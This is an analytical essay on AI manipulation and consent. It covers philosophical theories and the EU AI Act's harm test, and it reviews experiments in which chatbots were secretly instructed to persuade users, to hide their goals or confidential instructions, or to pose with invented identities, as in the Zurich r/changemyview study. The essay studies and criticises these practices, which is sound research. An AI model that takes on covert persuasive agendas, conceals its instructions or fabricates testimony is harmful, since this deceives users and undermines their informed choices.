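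Other explanations concern how manipulators treat people. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers" and don't care whether a reason is good so long as it works. Massimo Renzo adds that manipulators use a person's own ability to reason to serve the manipulators' ends. They do this even when they want the person to succeed, because they still impose that goal instead of letting the person decide whether and how to pursue it. On this view, Irving does treat Tonya badly in one respect, even if his motives are good.

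Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a particular relationship. This fits commercial chatbots well, since people expect different things from an adviser, a salesperson and a friend. Noggle explains the wrong more simply, saying that manipulation works by inducing mistakes and mistakes are bad. This may not explain why people often experience manipulation as a violation, since a mistake in arithmetic doesn't feel like one, even if somebody else caused it.

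### What the savings account costs

The harm test works best when the loss is large. Suppose the operator earned its commission on a risky investment instead of a savings account, and the chatbot's false deadline hurried a user into losing £4,000 of their £5,000. A regulator could act without deciding whether manipulation is essentially secrecy, trickery or pressure, and without proving that anyone planned the lie. It would still have to show that the chatbot used a deceptive or manipulative technique, which protects an honest chatbot whose reasonable advice happened to lose money.

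Whether recommending an ordinary savings account counts as harmful depends on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose the user's £5,000 is earning nothing, the recommended account pays 3% a year and a rival pays 4%. After a year, the user will be £150 better off than if they had done nothing, but £50 worse off than if they had received impartial advice. Sabour and colleagues made the second comparison, since they counted every option except the best as harmful. The wording of Article 5 suggests a comparison with the decision the user would otherwise have taken, which might have been to leave the money where it was.

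Even on the less favourable comparison, £50 is unlikely to count as significant harm. But if 100,000 people followed the same advice, together they would lose £5 million a year. A chatbot that gives slightly biased advice to everyone who asks is likely to cause small losses like these across many people. The Act refers to harm to groups as well as individuals, so a regulator could argue for adding the losses together. It is uncertain whether this would succeed, because the Commission prefers a narrow reading.

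The test is even harder to apply when people disagree about which outcomes are bad. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots changed participants' minds about political issues. No one can say neutrally that a person was harmed by coming to support a new tax, even if the chatbot persuaded them with a false statistic.

If the recommended account is the best on the market, none of the three variants is unacceptable under the harm test. The user in variant B might find out a month later that the deadline was a lie, check every other bank and discover that they could not have done better. They could still be angry with the operator, even without wanting to move their money.

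## Consent as the test, in philosophy and in experiments

On the consent view, influence is acceptable when the person influenced has agreed to it. A user who believes the false deadline can therefore object even if they lose nothing by it, because they agreed to get advice about savings and the operator used the conversation to trick them.

### What permission changes

Consent can make the difference between a permissible act and a serious wrong. A surgeon may cut a patient who has agreed to an operation, and a boxer may hit an opponent in the ring but not a spectator. Perhaps consent can also make it permissible to influence someone's mind in ways that would otherwise be wrong.

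A magician, for example, hides what she is doing, gives people false beliefs and exploits predictable failures of attention. Several of the usual definitions would count this as manipulation, but the audience has no complaint, because they paid to be fooled. If she uses the same misdirection to steal someone's watch, she has gone beyond what they agreed to.

The consent view also explains why variant C, in which the chatbot keeps bringing up the account, is sometimes fine. If the user had begun by saying, "I always put this sort of thing off, so keep asking until I've done it," the same messages would be a service to them.

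The consent test also doesn't require anyone to decide which reasons are good or which outcomes are harmful, so it is easier to apply to political persuasion than the harm test. It allows for different preferences, since one person may want a chatbot that argues back while another wants one that only answers the question.

However, most acceptable influence happens without permission. A colleague who points out an error in your spreadsheet doesn't ask first, and you can't consent to an argument in detail before you have heard it. Defenders of the consent view therefore have to say that only some influence needs permission, presumably the kind that would otherwise be objectionable. To identify that kind, they still need a theory of hidden influence, trickery or pressure. Consent works better as a waiver of a complaint the person would otherwise have had than as a definition of acceptable influence.

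A person's consent to being influenced removes only that person's complaint. A voter can agree to let a campaign's chatbot influence her by any method, but her neighbours will also live under the government she helps to elect.

### The conditions of valid consent

Valid consent usually requires disclosure, understanding and voluntariness, meaning freedom from controlling pressure. The person must also be competent to decide and must give permission, which is more than failing to object.

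Faden, Beauchamp and King, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, distinguish two meanings of "informed consent". One is an autonomous authorisation, which a person gives intentionally, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. The other is compliance with an institution's rules, such as getting a signature on the approved form. A patient who signs without understanding the operation has consented only in the institutional sense. Disclosure is mainly a means to understanding, and a doctor who needs an operation that she has performed a hundred times may understand it without any disclosure.

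Consent requires substantial understanding, not full understanding, because nobody understands everything about what they agree to. A user doesn't need to know how a language model works, but does need to know what would matter to their decision. On the money-advice website, a notice that "we may receive remuneration from selected partners" discloses a possible financial interest, but many readers would not gather from it that the chatbot will recommend the same account to everyone.

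According to Faden and colleagues, coercion always controls a person and rational persuasion never does, while manipulation ranges from slight influence to almost complete control. The degree of control depends largely on how hard the person finds the manipulation to resist. A patient's consent may therefore still be valid after a little flattery from a doctor.

### A circle, and some ways out of it

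Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but they agree much less about which influences are manipulative. Defining manipulation as influence to which the person has not validly consented would not settle that question if consent is valid only when it was obtained without manipulation, because the definition would be circular.

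Suppose the savings chatbot first says that people who are serious about money usually let it be frank with them, then asks the user whether it may be frank. The user says yes. To find out whether the sales pitch that follows is manipulative, we have to know whether the "yes" was valid. That depends on whether the opening flattery was manipulative, which is the same kind of question we started with.

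One way to avoid this circularity is to define manipulation without reference to consent, for example as trickery or as influence that works by causing mistakes. But consent then no longer helps explain what manipulation is.

Another approach is to state the conditions of consent without using the word "manipulation". A regulator could require that the operator disclose a fixed list of facts, that the user pass a short test of understanding and be able to refuse without penalty, and that the request for permission appear in standard wording before the chatbot says anything. Because the chatbot would not make the request, it could not use flattery to get permission. Any such list will miss new tricks, but it is easier to apply than a theory of manipulation.

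Faden and colleagues offer a third approach, which is to ask how hard an influence is to resist. We can judge this without first deciding whether the influence is manipulative. The test suits nagging better than deception, because a user who believes in a false deadline doesn't try to resist it. The deadline undermines consent by damaging the user's understanding, so a test of consent can't rely on resistance alone.

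### Permission in advance and permission in the small print

People at a magic show consent to being deceived without knowing how the tricks work. So consent to a type of influence can be valid even if the person knows none of the details. If consent required those details, users could hardly consent to persuasion by chatbots, because neither they nor the operator can preview every message. But the audience at a magic show does know roughly what kind of deception to expect, that it won't involve their savings, and when it will end.

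A coaching app is a harder case because people use it for months. Suppose a user asks an app to make them run three times a week and ticks a box allowing it to use guilt. Then, one wet morning, the user tells it to stop. The app could follow the later instruction or the earlier one, as Ulysses' crew did when they kept him tied to the mast.

People sometimes have good reason to bind themselves, but they can usually withdraw consent. A person who can no longer stop an influence seems to be under its control. A reasonable compromise might be for the app to ask once whether the user wants to stop, and then obey. Permission to make someone feel guilty about missing a run also doesn't cover making them feel guilty about cancelling their subscription.

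Terms of service usually produce consent only in the institutional sense. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network. Its terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of participants missed this clause. They clicked "agree" deliberately and without pressure, but they did not know what they were agreeing to.

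People can accept terms they haven't read. Passengers who board a bus without reading the conditions of carriage have plausibly accepted those they could reasonably expect, but no others. If an advice website appears impartial and mentions its commission only in paragraph 14 of its terms, the operator therefore has a weak case that users accepted the commission.

### Endorsement afterwards

Sometimes people cannot ask for consent in advance. Friends who plan a surprise party, or who trick a stubborn man into seeing a doctor about his chest pains, can only hope that the person will endorse what they did after finding out.

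The philosopher Robert Arrington (1982) defended advertising partly by arguing that most of the desires it had given him were his own, because he fully accepted them and bought the same products again without regret. If the user in variant A reads about the commission a week later and doesn't mind, it is hard to insist on their behalf that the chatbot wronged them.

Endorsement is a problematic test because the person giving it has already been changed by the influence. Philosophers who write about free will discuss an extreme case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls global manipulation, in which someone reprograms most or all of another person's mental states, for instance by directly engineering the brain. A competent programmer would also make the victim happy with the result, so the victim's approval would be an effect of the manipulation and not evidence that it was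 acceptable.

A chatbot could do something similar on a smaller scale. Suppose an operator has told its chatbot to make a lonely user dependent on it. Over three months, the chatbot persuades her that her friends never understood her and that sensible people let an AI guide them. A researcher then shows her the operator's instructions, and she says she is glad of them. She knows what caused her new outlook and is content with it, so this counts as endorsement. But she is judging the instructions by standards she got from the chatbot.

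People dislike admitting that they made a bad decision, even when nobody has tampered with their standards. Someone who has already moved £5,000 has a motive to conclude that the chatbot treated them fairly.

John Christman proposed a remedy in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), which considers when a desire is a person's own. His test concerns the process that produced the desire, not the result. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development while attending to that process, or would not have resisted had they attended to it. The test also requires that nothing inhibited the person's ability to reflect on the process, and that their reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

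This handles the lonely user much better. The question is whether she would have resisted three months ago if she had been able to watch the chatbot turning her against her friends. Most people would have. If she would not resist now, that is arguably because the chatbot has damaged her ability to reflect critically on its influence, and Christman's further condition rules out such damage.

In variant A, the persuasion fails the test for users who would have objected to the undisclosed commission and passes for those who would not have cared. This seems right as an account of who has a complaint. It is less practical as a guide for the operator, because the operator must decide whether to mention the commission before knowing whether the user would object.

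The test works less well for beliefs, because attention to a process doesn't expose every fault in it. Suppose someone changes their mind about a tax because a chatbot quoted a false statistic. They could attend closely to the conversation, see how the statistic persuaded them, and have no reason to resist. The test gives the right answer only if we imagine that they also knew the statistic was false. Its result then depends on which facts we imagine the person knowing, and that choice needs its own justification.

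The test can also condemn good influence. A man who dislikes machines might resist any change of mind brought about by a chatbot, even one based on a sound argument about his blood pressure. Christman's requirement of minimal rationality may not rule out his case, since his dislike could be coherent. In later work, Christman asks instead whether a person would feel alienated from a trait after reflecting on how it arose. This helps if the man would have resisted the process but is comfortable with the conclusion.

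The test is still partly circular. We have to know which influences inhibit reflection before we can set them aside, and a theory of manipulation was supposed to identify influences of roughly that kind. But it is easier to agree that exhaustion, isolation and months of flattery make reflection difficult than to agree on a definition of manipulation.

### Consent to a study and consent to persuasion

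People who sign a research consent form typically agree to answer questions, spend a set amount of time and let the researchers keep the data, but not necessarily to be persuaded. A form that describes "a conversation with an AI about public issues" is accurate, but the same words would also describe a conversation in which the AI only asked questions.

Researchers who study persuasion often don't tell participants everything, because people who know the hypothesis may behave differently. Leaving out information, such as the purpose of the study, is called incomplete disclosure, while causing participants to believe something false, for example by inventing a charity, is called deception. In a debriefing afterwards, the researchers explain what they hid or made up.

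The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows researchers to deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. Researchers may not deceive people about a study expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain any deception as early as feasible and let participants withdraw their data.

A debriefing can correct a false belief and let participants withdraw their data, but it can't supply the missing consent, because consent has to come before the event. At best, it gives participants a chance to endorse what happened, and that endorsement has the same problems as any other.

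Authorised deception is closer to the magic show. Researchers tell people beforehand that they will be unaware of, or misled about, some aspect of the study, and ask them to agree. One exemption from the ordinary US federal rules for human research covers studies of harmless behavioural interventions. A study of this kind that involves deception qualifies only if participants have agreed to the deception in this way.

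Researchers can also manipulate people into joining a study. In *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants* (2013), Joseph Millum and Amulya Mandava use cases adapted from the experience of clinical researchers to argue that all manipulation disrespects autonomy and is therefore pro tanto wrong, but that only deceptive manipulation invalidates consent. On their view, if one recruiter is especially charming to a patient because she knows he likes her, and another falsely implies that the experimental drug will help him, both treat him badly, but only the second invalidates his consent.

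This makes the test less circular, because consent can survive some manipulation. It also puts the emphasis on deception, which suits most experiments on AI persuasion, where false descriptions of the study are common and charm and pressure at recruitment are a minor concern. Arguably, the lie also has to matter to the decision to take part, since a participant who would have joined just as readily after hearing the truth has less to complain about than one who would have refused.

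### What three experiments told their participants

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Most talked with a chatbot that had a covert goal, and the rest read one-sided information cards. The researchers then tested whether participants would act on their views, for instance by giving up part of a promised bonus.

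For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose AI assistant and paid 3,160 registered American voters to use it in everyday life. For about 1,400 of them, the assistant argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to every citizen) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The table compares what these two teams told participants with what Sabour and colleagues told theirs.

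| | Akbulut and colleagues | Sabour and colleagues | Velez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told before | Finance and health: they were beta-testing an AI platform. Policy: local non-profits were partners in the study | The study concerned personalised AI help with decisions, using imaginary scenarios | The length, pay and set-up steps, and that they might encounter persuasive information |
| Misled about or not told | The non-profits, funds and supplements did not exist, and the chatbot had a covert goal | Two of the three agents had a hidden aim of steering users to bad options | The assistant had secret instructions to argue against some users' views |
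| Told afterwards | An explanation by video and text, with a compulsory quiz | The true aims, the best option in each scenario and why others might be harmful | The paper describes no debriefing |
| Ethics review | An internal Google DeepMind board with independent academics as chairs | Approval from the University of Hong Kong | Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt |

Akbulut and colleagues used the most elaborate deception. In the policy experiments, they prevented participants from leaving the browser window so that nobody could look up the non-profits, which were invented. In the finance experiments, participants could stake a bonus on their chosen funds and were told that a "Historical Market Replay" would decide the return. They also had to pass a quiz on how the stake would pay out. In the debriefing, the researchers explained that there had been no replay.

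The researchers invented the products because they wanted decisions that felt real but thought it indefensible to cause real harm. They also used their most adversarial instructions only in conversations with simulated users, where no person would read the results. The compulsory quiz after the debriefing is a good safeguard, because people who have finished a paid task may click through an explanation without reading it. However, the browser restriction stopped participants from opening another tab, an ordinary protection against persuasion that users of the money-advice website still have.

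Sabour and colleagues had to invent less because they presented the decisions as imaginary. They mainly concealed whose side the agent was on. That is a small omission compared with a made-up charity, but this fact matters most for consent to persuasion. Concealing it also made the debriefing important for participants' welfare. Some had just heard an AI recommend self-blame as a response to criticism at work. The researchers explained why this could be harmful and invited anyone who felt worse to contact them.

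Only Velez and colleagues' consent procedure, as they describe it, mentioned persuasion in advance. Its phrase "persuasive information" could mean almost anything, including a news article the assistant happened to find. Participants knew that something in the study might try to influence them, but they didn't know that the assistant would do so, on which subject, or in which direction. Many people might accept a warning about persuasive material but still object to a secret agenda in a tool they use to plan trips and look things up.

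They would also have had difficulty finding out. The secret instructions were headed "Private confidential goals", and the assistant's default model kept them confidential when asked about them in simulated exchanges before the launch. An earlier pilot included all 4,423 people who had enrolled. For some of them, the assistant argued that social media is good for mental health and steered web searches towards favourable evidence. It was instructed never to disclose this bias, and to stop all of this if a user showed signs of distress.

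Telling participants about the pilot straight away would have alerted them to the main trial. That reason no longer applied after the last survey. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later, which might have justified a further delay, but they cancelled it. They may have told participants everything afterwards without mentioning it in the paper. If they never told them, the risk to any one person was small, particularly as the covert arguments barely changed people's views, but participants lost the chance to object.

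### The experiment on r/changemyview

People in these studies at least knew they were in a study, but the members of r/changemyview, a discussion forum on Reddit, did not. Members post an opinion they hold, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. The forum had about 3.8 million members in 2025 and banned undisclosed AI-generated comments.

University of Zurich researchers used dozens of accounts to post AI-written comments on Reddit's r/changemyview from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 such comments. Readers had no way to know that an AI had written them, and many were about painful or divisive subjects.

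Some of the accounts also had false life stories, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

The researchers also tried to tailor comments to their readers. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that a second AI inferred a member's age, race, gender, location and political beliefs from their past posts. According to iAfrica, the researchers instructed the models to disregard ethical concerns, falsely claiming that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, when the researchers had never asked them.

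The researchers informed the forum's moderators only after the posting ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April 2025. By the researchers' preliminary count, the AI comments earned deltas at a higher rate than most human members.

The researchers, who asked the moderators not to name them, defended the study. They said the setting was ethical because members of the forum ask for arguments against their own views, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They also said they had read every comment before posting it to check that it was not harmful. They admitted breaking the forum's rule and apologised, but believed the subject was important enough to justify it.

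The first of these arguments deserves to be taken seriously, because the members had asked strangers to change their minds and so had agreed to be persuaded more clearly than participants in most experiments. But they had asked other people, arguing under the forum's rules, and their general permission didn't cover invented testimony. When someone writes "as a rape survivor, I think", readers treat the comment as evidence of what at least one survivor believes. If no such person exists, readers who are persuaded have changed their minds partly because of evidence that someone made up.

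The argument from necessity is weaker. Even if nobody could run this exact study with members' knowledge, that is a reason to run it secretly only if the study was worth deceiving them. Necessity also doesn't explain the false identities, since the AI could have argued without claiming to be anyone in particular. The researchers could also have approached the moderators. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers who asked first, and pointed to studies it had joined. OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything.

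A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article suggested another possibility, drawing on the ethicist Sissela Bok's work on secrecy. A society can approve secret war plans in general without seeing any particular plan. Similarly, researchers could have asked members whether they would accept some deceptive comments, at unspecified times, for the sake of research. The reader suspected that most would have said no. If so, the difficulty of getting consent was good evidence that members would not have accepted the experiment.

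The ethics review did not prevent any of this. The university later said that an ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules fully, but that its advice was not binding. The moderators said that the committee had reviewed the use of arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers then switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

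After the moderators complained, the ethics commission told them that it had investigated and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It declined to block publication, saying it had no power to do so. It also considered risks such as trauma minimal and thought that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate to their importance.

Few others were as relaxed about the study. Reddit called it an "improper and highly unethical experiment", as Ho (2025) reports, and said it was making formal legal demands against the researchers. The accounts the moderators had listed were suspended. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Peter Kirchschlaeger, an ethics professor, objected that the people involved had received too little information and not given explicit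 consent, according to the University of Lucerne's *Secret ‘AI’ experiment* (2025).

In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias (2025) also judged the experiment unethical. Sarah Gilbert worried about the forum as well as its members, and asked whether people would still trust that they were not arguing with bots. No individual's consent could have covered that harm, since the forum belongs to everyone who uses it.

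Within days, the university said it would investigate and would review how it assesses such projects. The researchers voluntarily decided not to publish their results, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). Members learned what had happened to them mainly because the moderators told them.

### How a study could measure consent

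None of the experiments described so far measured informed consent to AI persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues came closest to measuring understanding, but they gave their quiz after the debriefing, when the persuasion was already over. Before revealing the agent's aims, Sabour and colleagues asked people whether it had been helpful, which measures approval. Velez and colleagues asked users whether they would keep using the assistant, but the users didn't know about its instructions.

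A study that measured consent would have to begin by telling participants that a chatbot was going to try to change their minds, and on which issue, in which direction, for whose benefit and by what kinds of method. A general warning such as "You may encounter persuasive information" would not be enough. A short quiz could then test whether participants had understood. This would be more reliable than asking them, since most would probably say they had.

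Participants would also need a real alternative, such as a neutral conversation of the same length for the same pay. If refusing meant losing £8, agreement would partly reflect how much people wanted the money. The share who refused would be one of the main results, and researchers would lose it if they screened these people out without counting them.

Suppose 1,000 people receive the offer, 600 choose the persuasive conversation, and 450 of those pass the quiz. The usual consent form might have recorded consent from nearly all 1,000, but only 45% agreed to the persuasion and understood what they were agreeing to.

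After the conversation, the researchers could show these 450 people the system prompt and a list of the chatbot's false claims, then ask whether they were content with how their views had changed. If 360 said yes, the endorsement rate would be 80%, but the persuasion itself might have produced some of that endorsement.

As a check based on Christman's test, the researchers could recruit another group with the same initial views and show them the same transcripts, prompt and list of errors, without having them talk to the chatbot first. They could then ask whether these people would be content to have their own minds changed in this way. If only 50% said yes, the gap of 30 percentage points would be a sign that talking to the chatbot had produced part of the approval.

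The gap could have other causes. For example, people may be more forgiving of a chatbot that answered their own questions than people who only read someone else's conversation with it. Researchers could help test this by having the readers first talk with the same chatbot about an unrelated subject, so that both groups had used it.

Asking for consent also changes who takes part. If 600 people agree and 400 refuse, those who agree may be more open-minded, or more confident that nobody can fool them. Researchers could randomly assign the willing participants to a persuasive or a neutral conversation and soundly estimate the effect on them, but not on the people who refused. That would not matter for a company that persuades only people who agree to it, but it would for one that never asks, because the people who would have refused have the clearest complaint.

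## Whether persuasion works better when its purpose is hidden

To get informed consent to persuasion, a company would first have to tell users what its chatbot was trying to do. If chatbots persuade people much better when users don't know this, companies have a reason not to tell them. Several experiments from 2026 provide evidence on how much difference users' knowledge makes. In some, researchers told only part of the participants about the chatbot's aim, while in others they instructed the chatbot to hide it.

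### What the two views predict

On the hidden-influence view, manipulation works partly because people don't notice it, so disclosing the speaker's purpose should weaken it. Disclosure should weaken rational persuasion much less, since a good argument for a tax is still good when the listener knows the speaker wants the tax. Researchers could therefore run the same conversation with and without a disclosure and treat the difference in persuasion as the part of the effect that depended on concealment.

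The difference in persuasion between hidden and disclosed purposes is an imperfect measure of manipulation. Some people who learn that a chatbot is meant to change their minds will start rejecting its good arguments along with its bad ones. Others will sensibly discount its arguments because a speaker with an aim tends to leave out evidence on the other side. If a user hears ten true facts in favour of a savings account and then learns that the recommendation earns a commission, the facts are still true, but they are weaker evidence that the account is the best one available.

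The consent view predicts that some people would decline the conversation if they knew its purpose, and that some who found out later would complain. It doesn't predict how well the persuasion works, because a person can object to a secret sales pitch that failed or agree to an open one that succeeds. Disclosure could still be worth having even if it left the persuasion as strong as before, because the people who carried on would have known what they were agreeing to.

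### Recognising persuasion and resisting it

Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced the idea of persuasion knowledge in 1994. Through years of dealing with shops, advertisements and other people, we learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use. When we recognise an attempt to persuade us, we draw on this knowledge to decide how to respond. A shopper who recognises "only two left at this price" as a sales tactic may check another website before buying.

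Reactance, which Jack Brehm described in 1966, is resistance that comes from feeling pushed. People who think someone is threatening their freedom to decide may reject a conclusion because of the pressure, and sometimes move toward the opposite view. But people can recognize a persuasion attempt without reacting this way. For example, most patients know that their dentist is trying to persuade them to floss, and few resent it.

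If either process occurs, a disclosure should matter only when people learn something new from it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) draws this conclusion from earlier research on sponsored Facebook posts and reports an experiment testing whether it holds for chatbots.

### An AI label and a disclosure of intent

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. A notice that does only this leaves out the chatbot's purpose. In the last week of July, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared such a notice with one that also revealed the purpose.

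Their participants were 1,500 UK adults. Each gave their opinion of one of 60 policies, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and gave their opinion again. The chatbot had the fact-heavy instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues found worked best, including an order not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

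One group of 509 people saw no notice. Another 494 first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge, which said they were about to talk to a chatbot and not a person, and a banner repeated this throughout the conversation. The remaining 497 saw the same card with a warning that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion". Their card also named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted part of its system prompt, described its method, and said it had been instructed to hide its goal.

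Every participant used the same chatbot. The notices appeared only on the survey pages, and the chatbot's server received no information about which notice a participant had seen, so the chatbot could not adapt its responses to the notice.

| Outcome | No notice | AI label | AI label and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude change (points out of 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Awareness of being persuaded (1–7) | 4.63 | 4.49 | 5.20 |
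| Perceived manipulation (1–7) | 2.57 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Arguing back, mostly in one's head (1–7) | 3.45 | 3.60 | 4.09 |
| Anger (1–7) | 1.72 | 1.74 | 1.87 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot (0–100) | 63 | 64 | 59 |
| Acceptability of the campaign's methods (1–7) | 4.85 | 4.80 | 4.46 |

The first row shows raw averages. The other rows show estimates from the researchers' statistical models for a person who began at the midpoint of the attitude scale.

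The AI label made almost no difference to persuasion. After adjustment for people's initial opinions, the labelled and unlabelled groups differed by 0.06 points, and the results were precise enough to rule out a difference of 3.7 points, the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The label also left perceived manipulation and warmth almost unchanged. Also disclosing the intent to persuade reduced attitude change by a further 6.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values) from 4.4 to 9.3. The estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 issues.

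### Why the AI label did so little

Of the participants who saw the label, 98% remembered it afterwards. But it gave them no new information, since 98% of the group that saw no label also knew they had been talking to a chatbot. In that group, 29.5% remembered a label that had never appeared.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite two earlier results that fit this one. Gallegos and colleagues (2026) found that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories about equally whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a human. The second result also suggests that labelling would have little effect even on people who had not guessed they were talking to an AI.

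There is some evidence that labeling a chatbot as an AI could make it more persuasive. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant, although a language model wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. People in pilot studies had described AI as having fixed positions or no real opinions, so participants who thought their partner was an AI may have seen little point in trying to change its mind.

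These findings don't contradict the UK experiment, where almost everyone already knew about the AI, but they are harder to reconcile with the results on conspiracy theories. The subject may matter, since people have reason to defend a firmly held theory whoever is listening but may not bother to defend a mild preference for morning exercise.

The null results are evidence against the label only as protection from persuasion, so Article 50 still has a purpose. On the consent view, people are entitled to know they are talking to a machine, because some would rather not discuss politics with one, however persuasive it is. The results also provide little evidence about AI-written posts in social media feeds, where readers often have no way other than a label to tell who or what wrote them.

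### What the disclosure of intent changed

People who had read the chatbot's instructions were more aware of the attempt to persuade them and argued back more, but were not significantly angrier. In their messages, 15.5% openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with about 7% in each of the other groups. This looks more like persuasion knowledge than reactance. Arguing back can also be a sign of reactance, but people who were mainly reacting against pressure would probably have been angrier and less likely to move towards the position the chatbot was promoting, as this group did by 6.3 points.

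The disclosure also worsened opinions of the campaign. Compared with people who saw only the AI label, informed participants rated its methods 0.34 points less acceptable on the seven-point scale and supported penalties for it 0.35 points more strongly. Even so, on average they rated the acceptability of the methods slightly above the neutral point of 4, and rated how far the chatbot had tried to manipulate them below it. Many people evidently did not object very strongly to a chatbot secretly instructed to change their minds, even after reading the instructions.

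About a fifth of the informed group could not correctly recall the disclosure afterwards. If the disclosure affected only those who did, it reduced their attitude change by about 8.6 points. But reading on a card that a chatbot is meant to change their opinion may also make people want to look independent, so some participants could have reported less change than they felt. The experiment doesn't show how many did.

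The disclosure also combined the chatbot's aim, its position, its method and its orders to conceal all three, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its goal seems likely to arouse more suspicion than learning only that it has a goal. A campaign whose chatbot had no such orders might therefore lose less persuasive effect by disclosing its purpose.

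Participants also had to complete two rounds of conversation. This made persuasion easier to measure, but it removed the choice to leave after reading the card, which is the choice that matters most on the consent view. In ordinary life, some people would close the window at that point. Only five participants left the study while a card was on the screen, four of them in the intent group, but participants were there for paid work and so had a reason to stay. Those who stayed did not hurry through the conversation, and wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no notice.

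Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested one model with one style of argument, on issues where Hackenburg and colleagues had found people relatively easy to persuade. They note that people might stop paying attention to such notices after seeing many of them, and that a campaign could lie about its purpose, so they suggest making disclosures legally binding and open to audit. The EU's regulation on political advertising is a possible template. It requires advertisers to identify political advertisements and their sponsors, and to explain their main targeting criteria when they use personal data.

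### A general warning

A much less specific warning had about as large an effect in the United States. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 people discussed political topics with a language model instructed to shift their views. A brief warning explained that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning reduced belief change by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%) and did not significantly reduce general trust in generative AI.

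This suggests that reminding people that a chatbot can have an agenda may be enough to make them much harder to persuade, even if they don't see its instructions or learn which position it favours. That makes protection easier to provide, because a school or a browser could give such a warning without the chatbot company's cooperation.

It also makes the results less direct evidence for the hidden-influence view. A general warning doesn't reveal the particular influence, so it must protect people mainly by making them more careful or more suspicious. A suspicious user may also discount what an honest chatbot with no agenda says. Disclosing one chatbot's instructions is less likely to have this side effect, because it gives people no particular reason to distrust other chatbots.

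### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found a different result for shopping. In the experiment, 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States were asked to choose a book, which they expected to receive afterwards, from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. A computer randomly picked a fifth of the books people saw to be the sponsored ones, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

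Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others asked a chatbot for recommendations. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models and showed five books at a time. In one condition, it merely put the sponsored book first and used the catalogue's descriptions. In the other three, it had instructions to steer people towards the sponsored book.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
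|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot persuades strongly, purpose hidden | 61.2% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| Chatbot persuades strongly, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot persuades subtly, purpose hidden | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first made little difference on the search page or in the chat, so people's choices changed because the chatbot was instructed to persuade them, not because they were talking to a chatbot. All five models had similar effects.

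Participants in the labelled condition learned in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and they saw a "Sponsored" label beside the promoted books. The share choosing those books was 5.7 percentage points lower than without these disclosures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Labels may still have an effect, since the confidence interval (adjusted for the number of comparisons) runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. But strong persuasion had raised the share about 41 points above chance, so even a fall of 15.2 points would be well short of the halving found in the two studies of political persuasion.

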